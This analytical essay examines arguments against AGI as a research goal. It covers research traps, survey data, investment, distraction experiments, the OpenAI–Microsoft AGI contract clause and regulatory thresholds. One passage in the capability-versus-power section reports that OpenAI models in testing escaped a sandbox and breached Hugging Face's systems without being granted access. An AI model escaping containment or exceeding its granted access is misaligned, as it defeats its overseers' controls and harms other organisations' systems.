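The fourth premise in the case against AGI is that its pursuit takes money and attention from better-defined work. That could be a poor use of resources even if people forecast AGI's arrival correctly. The trade-off is greater for some resources than for others. If a research council with £100 million to award gives £20 million to AGI, it has £20 million less for other work. But an investor who is excited about AGI may put in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI research at all.

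### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the most detailed case that the pursuit of AGI diverts research, in a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The sixteen authors include people from Google, the AI company Hugging Face and universities. They say that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, but they don't claim that it created them.

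The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal. The paper's examples are news stories and company web pages, including one of IBM's, that repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was. Salvaggio (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, gives a fuller example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, which follows a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. The description of AGI starts as something that can do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", weakens to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and ends as systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description could apply to a calculator.

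Better definitions would largely solve this problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers who favour AGI as a goal have already avoided it. They give the example of DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which called for people to investigate their disagreements openly.

"Supercharging bad science" covers three kinds of confusion that a vague goal encourages:

- **Measuring one thing and claiming another.** In the paper's example, researchers described a model as able to link specific objects with their wider visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination". The everyday word covers far more than they had tested.
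- **Treating a working product as a confirmed theory.** Salvaggio compares this to concluding, from a bridge that holds a load, that bridges understand gravity.
- **Presenting exploration as confirmation.** A team might try twenty changes to a model, find one that raises its score, and write the paper as though they had predicted it.

If AGI is left undefined, almost any improvement can be presented as a step towards it. But a team working on a program that reads mammograms could make all three mistakes too, and much of the criticism that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite is about machine learning in general. Researchers could test whether AGI makes matters worse by comparing papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with similar papers that don't, to see which results other laboratories can reproduce. The position paper relies on examples and argument instead.

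"Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Their formula ignores what an agent is rewarded for, so an environment that rewards forging cheques counts as much as an equally complex one that rewards treating patients. A defender could reply that strength is also worth measuring, even though strong people can use it to do harm. That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a measure, but it isn't a reason to build whatever scores highest.

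A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal with too little scientific, engineering or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example, because it reduces the question of what AI should do to what people will pay for. Another example is competing for the top score on popular benchmarks, which improves researchers' reputations even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues remain "somewhat skeptical" of ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles, for the same reason. Chollet wanted to encourage new approaches, but the benchmark's fame and heavy media coverage also give people an incentive to compete for high scores.

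Their historical example is less helpful to critics of AGI. For decades, most researchers neglected the neural networks on which today's AI depends, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Those systems, such as the one that configured Digital's computers, were narrow tools built to save labour. The kind of AI that the critics prefer was then in fashion, and the neglected method later produced both general models and better narrow ones. The example supports spreading research over several goals, whichever is in fashion.

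The name "generality debt" comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. Developers run up generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in, and its success on data it has not seen before. It notes that most papers whose arguments depend on generality don't define it. Salvaggio describes a political version of the problem, in which some experts accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will work out how to deal with climate change.

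"Normalized exclusion" means leaving communities and other disciplines out of decisions about what AI research is for. According to the paper, image-recognition software of the kind used by Google, Apple and Meta was still mistaking Black people for gorillas more than eight years after the problem came to light. This is also a failure of narrow AI. Salvaggio gives an example closer to AGI, which is that labour unions have had little say in it, although most people agree that its purpose is to transform labour.

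The paper's argument about computing power is more closely connected to AGI. Companies mostly pursue AGI by training ever larger models, and even top universities have only a fraction of the equipment this requires. A company can therefore determine which questions researchers study just by being the only place with the equipment to study them.

### What would replace the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more people help choose the goals, including users, specialists from other fields, and the workers who label training data. To follow the first recommendation, a team that now describes its work as progress towards AGI might instead aim to halve the number of drug names that a transcription program gets wrong in doctors' dictation. Anyone could then check whether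 the team had succeeded, and a doctor could say whether the goal was worth pursuing.

The paper also considers the view that AGI is a good guiding goal and only needs better definitions. In favour of this view, it says that the Levels of AGI grid could work like the standard levels for self-driving cars, with society agreeing on which risks matter at each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have three reasons for rejecting it:

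1. People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one large vision to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
2. The word has cultural associations that careful definitions can't remove. "Intelligence" and "generality" seem to promise help with every problem, so people can attach whatever hopes or fears support their request for money or power.
3. A community that is trying to build AGI can lose sight of what people need. If the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

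The first reason is only partly convincing, because a distant shared goal can coexist with many specific ones and help to organise them. DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while pursuing AGI. Salvaggio replies that scientists who want an ambitious project have plenty of others to choose from. The paper also accepts that strong agreement on a shared goal may be crucial in responding to climate change, so the disagreement is about whether AGI is a good shared goal.

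The replacement goal in the third reason, to "benefit human beings", has the same fault that the paper criticises in AGI. It is less specific than any definition of AGI in use, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients. These methods exist, but they test whether one product helps a certain group of people in a certain way. Those specific goals, rather than the general one, would guide the research, and they could also do so if the general goal were AGI.

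The second reason is the hardest to answer, because a researcher who defines AGI carefully in a paper cannot control how a chief executive or a minister uses the word.

### Testing a system with no stated use

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also object to AGI as an engineering goal. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their conclusion that developers should build well-defined systems instead. Much of their paper is about the origins of the AGI movement, which they trace to the eugenics tradition in Britain and America, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

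Engineers test a system against the conditions it is meant to work in. The maker of a program that reads mammograms first states those conditions, such as the types of scanner and the ages of the patients. It then collects scans that represent them and decides how many cancers the program may miss. If the program passes, a hospital knows that the result applies to those scanners and patients, and not to chest X-rays. A developer who advertises "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", a phrase Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite from Gebru and Torres, has skipped the first step. No set of tests can represent every environment, so nobody can say what a pass would mean.

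Some general-purpose technologies, such as computer processors, can be tested properly, but language models are harder to test. A processor's makers don't know every program that people will run on it, but they have specified what each instruction should do and can test whether it does that. If every instruction works, programmers can rely on the processor for uses that nobody has thought of yet. A language model has no such list of basic operations to check, so its success on a thousand tasks is weaker evidence about the next.

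People can test each use of a general model separately. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters can state the conditions of use, collect a few hundred letters, and count the mistakes in the summaries. The hospital couldn't use the result to judge whether the model can safely recommend doses, but it wouldn't need to know that to use the model for summaries. This kind of testing works less well for an agent that chooses its own next steps, because the agent may act outside the conditions the hospital tested.

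Gebru and Torres are therefore right that nobody can certify a system as safe for everything. But the problem comes from the system's generality and already affects general-purpose models that nobody calls AGI, so dropping the word would not solve it. A better definition would not solve it either if it only listed the abilities AGI should have, without stating where and how people will use them. On their podcast in December 2025, Bender and Hanna repeated the criticism that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal", and accused a new paper on AGI of trying to cover up this flaw.

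### What AI researchers would prefer

Many researchers seem to share the doubts about AGI as a priority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About 20 per cent of the 475 respondents were students. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents worked mainly for universities and 19 per cent for corporate research laboratories. Just over half were in North America.

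Critics most often quote the finding that 77 per cent of respondents prioritised designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", while the other 23 per cent put AGI first. Salvaggio reads this as evidence that AGI distracts from better-defined goals.

It is weaker support than it looks, because the two options don't exclude each other. Someone who wants to build AGI, but only if its benefits justify its risks, could sincerely choose the first. Hardly anyone would say they wanted a system with an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. It would have been more informative to ask researchers to divide a fixed budget between AGI and a list of specific applications.

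Other answers suggest that most respondents did not want to abandon AGI. TechSpot reports that 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82 per cent thought any AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned. So many apparently objected more to who would control AGI than to the attempt to build it.

The 77 per cent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If people with strong opinions about AGI were more likely to choose that topic, the result could be biased in either direction. AAAI published the report in March 2025, so respondents had not seen the models released in the following eighteen months.

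The survey also has some evidence on whether fashion determines what researchers study. According to the news site Mezha, 74 per cent of those who answered the questions about hype said it was driving research. They see these choices being made, and their opinion fits the idea of a goal lottery. But the questions were about hype over AI as a whole, and a researcher can follow a fashion for chatbots without any interest in AGI.

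### Where the money goes

Critics make a similar argument about investment. Hanna and Bender say that AGI helps technology executives to attract capital, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute where Hanna works, mocks the "SEVEN TRILLION DOLLARS" that it says Altman named as the price. AGI could attract capital even from an investor who thinks it unlikely. Suppose the investor gives a company a 5 per cent chance of building AGI, and values AGI at $20 trillion. On paper, that chance is worth $1 trillion, far more than any plausible profit from a better transcription program. Neither number has much evidence behind it, but if the assumed payoff is large enough, AGI will look like a better investment than almost anything else.

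*AI's False Gods* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, explains why disappointing products need not put investors off. It claims that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models". Present models make AGI seem more real to policymakers and the public, but when somebody points out the models' persistent faults, enthusiasts can say that AGI will be an entirely new kind of system without them. This lets enthusiasts treat the models' successes as evidence that AGI is coming without counting the failures against it.

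Salvaggio extends the argument to governments. He thinks politicians who face several connected crises are tempted by a technology presented as a solution to all of them, and warns that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". He would prefer governments to reward work on specific problems that people agree need solving.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they had spent the year before. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

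This spending is hard to divide between AGI and labour-saving tools. Some of it has little to do with AI, since Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses. Most of the rest goes on data centres, which run commercial products. The same chips can be used to train an experimental model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and the owners rent much of their capacity to other businesses. Even the cost of training a new model is partly spending on tools, because customers will use that model to translate documents and correct code.

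It is also unclear whether talk of AGI caused the spending. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related claim that warnings about AI destroying humanity have increased investment in it. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people more worried. The same explanation could apply to AGI. OpenAI had AGI in its charter four years before ChatGPT came out, so the ambition alone was evidently not enough to start a boom of this size. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because ChatGPT both impressed investors and made AGI seem more likely to them.

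Even if the critics are right that investors would have spent much less on AI without the hope of AGI, the money would not necessarily have gone to better-defined AI research. Meta might have returned it to shareholders, and Amazon might have built more warehouses. There is no strong reason to think that private investors would have funded a large programme of narrow tools instead.

The argument is stronger for things in short supply. If a few companies buy most of the advanced chips, a university group that wants to train a model to detect crop disease may have to pay more or wait longer. AAAI notes that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where the hardware is, and those who leave universities are no longer available to supervise students. But the crop researchers may also benefit, because they may be able to adapt a general model for much less than it would cost to train their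 own. Evidence on chip prices, waiting times and careers could show which effect is larger, and would be more useful than the total amount of investment.

Public research budgets are the clearest case of diversion, since a grant for one project leaves less for the others. In the AAAI survey, about 58 per cent of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics, though they weren't asked whether AGI was the reason.

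In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some people conclude that the money is being wasted, and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* presents the result as a verdict that the industry is heading for a dead end. If the respondents are right, scaling would be a dead end for a company whose only aim was AGI, but the larger models could still earn back their cost as tools.

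### Stories about extinction and worry about present harms

The best experimental evidence is about attention. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By then the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate treats such risks. Stories of AI escaping human control usually involve a system at least as capable as AGI, so critics see them as one way AGI draws attention away from problems such as biased decisions and faked pornography.

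*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant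 it would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
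|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

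P is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had any effect.

Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the critics predict, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The one change in the predicted direction, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjustment. It deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the larger experiment in June. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines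 they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about AI catastrophe doesn't make people in Britain and America stop worrying about present harms, at least in the short term. But reading five headlines in one sitting is different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a committee with time for four hearings has limited room for both.

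### The agendas of legislators and funders

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make harms that researchers have already documented less visible.

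AGI has certainly come to legislators' attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI and national security that the Federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. But one forum can't show what the attendees would otherwise have discussed.

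At least one group of legislators has considered both kinds of risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears about human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

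Experts' worries are not concentrated on AGI either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Of the top five, "dangerous capabilities" was the closest to the usual fears about AGI, and it got 21.6 per cent. However, the question covered only five years, which would have favoured nearer risks.

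The list also shows that risks are hard to sort into present and future ones. Criminals already use AI in cyber attacks, and people who fear AGI expect it to make such attacks much worse. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety calls the division between people concerned with present risks and those concerned with future ones misleading, and points out that the two groups have long worked together against autonomous weapons. It reports the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme dangers to divert attention from harms they are already causing, but doubts whether a company benefits from telling people its product will end humanity.

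Researchers could test for diversion directly by counting legislative hearings, bills and grants on deepfakes, discrimination and scams before and after AGI became a common subject. They could also compare countries where politicians often discuss AGI with countries where they rarely do. If work on present harms grew more slowly where AGI got the most attention, the critics would have the evidence that the headline experiments could not provide.

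## Can contracts, laws and safety plans depend on AGI being reached?

A law or contract that stops a payment or starts a safety duty when AGI arrives needs a more exact definition of AGI than a legislative hearing does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think nobody should plan around AGI's arrival. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

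### The contrast with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb made sense as a milestone because an explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and its effects were immediate. Its use contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and changed relations between states for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a clear sign that AGI has been reached, or immediate effects when it is.

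Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that it won't be obvious when AGI has been reached. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the two sides had different work in mind. A model may look close to AGI to someone who wants research summarised, and far from it to someone who wants a holiday booked without mistakes. People disagreed about Astra in much the same way.

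A nuclear bomb also has a physical threshold. Below a certain mass of uranium or plutonium, a chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction grows explosively. Researchers know of no comparable change when an AI system goes from slightly worse than people at most tasks to slightly better.

But an event can be important without being obvious at the time. The committee that dates American recessions usually announces them months after they begin, when many people have already lost their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people might identify AGI in retrospect, once its effects were clear. Historians could use a date set that way, but a safety rule that relied on it would start its precautions years too late.

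The comparison with the bomb also misleads people about military power. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its applications were transparent and armed forces had integrated them into their capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about economic rivalry. They estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and thought that putting AI to better use would matter more to a country than building AGI first.

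### How long adoption takes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden economic effects because a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Somebody has to turn a model into a useful product, employers have to train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, but it transformed society because it lasted so long.

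Sam Altman, who has good reason to want rapid adoption, now concedes part of this. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview, he had expected GPT-4 to shake up the software industry quickly in 2023. He said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. Although he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, he clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists much as he did before.

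Faster and more capable agents could remove some of the obstacles. Companies have often had to build a separate connection between an AI model and each program it uses. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called writing these connections a bottleneck, and that Astra can instead work through the screen, as an employee does. An insurer could let such an agent use its twenty-year-old claims software without rebuilding it. The insurer would still have to decide which claims the agent may settle and who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. It would also have to allow for mistakes, since Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on one test of computer use.

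Slow adoption offers less protection against harmful uses. Adoption is slow mainly because many people have to agree to it and change how they work, but a criminal can use an agent to break into a hospital's network without waiting for other people to do either.

AI companies face the fewest obstacles because they can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it. If each model helped to build a better one, and the better one helped even more, progress could accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this recursive self-improvement would go far, because some abilities may require real-world data that takes time to collect, computing power is limited, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong and that the effects could then be abrupt, so they want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

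METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, makes that concession more important because it weakens the assumption that AI research will continue at its old pace. But a doubling is far short of a runaway process, and faster research doesn't require a hospital to adopt the results any sooner.

The prospect of recursive self-improvement gives little reason to use AGI as the milestone. A program might be very good at AI research but bad at accounting, so recursive self-improvement could begin before AGI existed. A system could also do most office jobs without speeding up AI research much. Anyone worried about self-improvement would do better to measure the speed of AI research directly.

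### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AGI would be the point at which people lose control of AI. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system can solve specified tasks, from power, which is its ability to change the world. A model may be capable of working out the right dose of a drug, but it has the power to alter a patient's treatment only if the hospital connects it to the prescribing system. People can therefore keep even a very capable system as a tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that commercial incentives, with regulation where needed, will lead companies to do so.

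*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It reaches some of the same policy conclusions, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its author thinks it is especially important not to slow the development of defences, because an adversary could use AI to attack.

The distinction between capability and power is sound for most abilities. A program can't use chess to get into a hospital's prescribing system, however well it plays. The distinction is less reliable for the few abilities that can defeat controls. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment meant to contain them) and breached the systems of Hugging Face. Nobody had chosen to give them that access.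 A system good enough at finding security flaws can gain power its owners meant to withhold, whether or not it can do an accountant's job.

### What Microsoft could lose

Microsoft and OpenAI spent years trying to make a contract depend on AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traces the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It therefore planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

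Fortune (2025) describes a clause that would restrict Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore make the decision and stood to gain from it, because it would be freer to decide who could use its most valuable technology. Microsoft, which invested more than $13 billion, could lose access just when that technology became most useful. Microsoft was also barred from pursuing AGI independently, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

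The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition too loose to settle a dispute over so much money. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial test. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems would also have to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion.

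This definition favoured Microsoft because it put AGI a long way off. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion test was harder to apply than it looks, because the wording that Willison quotes from The Information requires systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. Suppose OpenAI's systems were earning $10 billion a year. One accountant might say they had the ability to generate $100 billion, since they would do so in ten years. Another might object that competitors would have better systems long before then. A test based on profits already received would have avoided this argument.

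The clause may have discouraged research on measurement. According to *Fortune*, *Wired* reported that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate a later declaration of AGI. If so, the contract gave OpenAI a reason to keep the concept vague, because a published standard could have been used against the company.

### A panel, and then a date

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what would change if the panel agreed. The following April, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that replaced these.

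| | October 2025: before verification | October 2025: after verification | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive | Continue through 2032, no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Access to OpenAI's models for developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | Azure's exclusivity ends | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
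| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue | Continue | End | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Continue until 2030 at the latest | End | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The October terms greatly reduced what Microsoft stood to lose from AGI. It would keep its access to models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, and it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But a verified declaration would still have cost it money, because OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with it. The announcement did not give the revenue share, but if it was 20 per cent, OpenAI would have saved $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft would have recovered roughly $0.5 billion of that through its stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI, leaving it about $1.5 billion worse off.

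The panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, since neither company would make the final decision. But OpenAI's announcement included no definition of AGI and no list of evidence for the experts to consider, so they could have disagreed for the same reasons that researchers do. Windows Central reports that Altman, speaking about AGI on a podcast after the deal, said "we never defined that". Yet in February 2026 the two companies jointly stated that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed. Altman may have been speaking about the AI industry in general, but outsiders could not know what the panel would be asked to verify.

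The April amendment made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early by declaring AGI. In return, it got a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence but gained a more predictable income until 2030. It also stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure.

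The end of the clause is good but not conclusive evidence against using AGI as a contract term. According to The Decoder, the immediate reason for the negotiations was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which might have breached the old terms. A bad definition was therefore not the only reason to renegotiate. But the companies did choose to use a date and a sum of money in place of an event that experts would have had to recognise.

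### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In a January 2025 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". According to the Hindustan Times, he went further days before the launch of Astra in September 2026, calling it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

On 3 September, Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached. Siegler, quoting The New Stack, reports that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead.

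The two men did not flatly contradict each other, since someone can think a word is vague and still believe it applies to a particular machine. Brockman also conceded a point that Narayanan and Kapoor had made. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he had once predicted that AGI would arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

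OpenAI was more cautious in writing. Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page did not declare Astra to be AGI. The launch results also left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. This omission is important because the charter defines AGI in terms of economic work.

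If the October terms had still been in force, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong financial reason to ask for the missing evidence. Without those terms, Brockman could present his claim about AGI as a personal opinion, which brought OpenAI publicity without committing it to anything. The contract had given the companies a reason to argue about what AGI means, but it had also discouraged careless claims.

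### A legal threshold for general models

Governments have regulated general AI systems without deciding whether they are AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to "general-purpose AI models", which display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The Act does not require these models to match human performance on any task.

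"Significant generality" is vague too, so the European Commission added a numerical threshold in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as having it if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

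The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

Engineers can estimate the number of operations for a typical language model with a simple formula:

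Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, enough for it to count as general-purpose but well below the higher threshold. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the stricter duties apply.

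A developer can do this calculation before training starts, whereas every proposed test of AGI requires a system that has already been built. But computing power measures what went into a model, not what it can do. As training methods improve, a newer model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold and to designate models below it as posing systemic risk. A developer may also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it is above the threshold.

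The number determines which duties apply, but it doesn't give anyone the power to approve a model in advance. In August 2026, the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, according to The Next Web. It can evaluate a model if the documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model or its source code. These powers begin only once the model is on the market.

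The United States has taken a less predictable approach. According to The Next Web, a June 2026 executive order allows developers to give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The process gives a definite answer without a public definition, but developers can't calculate the answer themselves and outsiders can't check it. The consequences are small for now because participation is voluntary.

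### Thresholds for particular dangers

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of particular abilities at which the company must take extra precautions. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

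In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. According to TechSpot, it had found two previously unknown flaws during evaluation and run code of its choice on hardened browsers. OpenAI had already slowed the release to do more safety testing. It then limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers and trained the public version to refuse requests for attack code.

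None of these decisions depended on whether Astra was AGI. A program that could do nothing except break into computers would need similar restrictions. They would be unnecessary for a system that could do every office job but knew little about security. Engineers can also use the Critical threshold to decide what to test and which abilities to restrict. If they knew only that a system was AGI, they would still have to work out what was dangerous about it.

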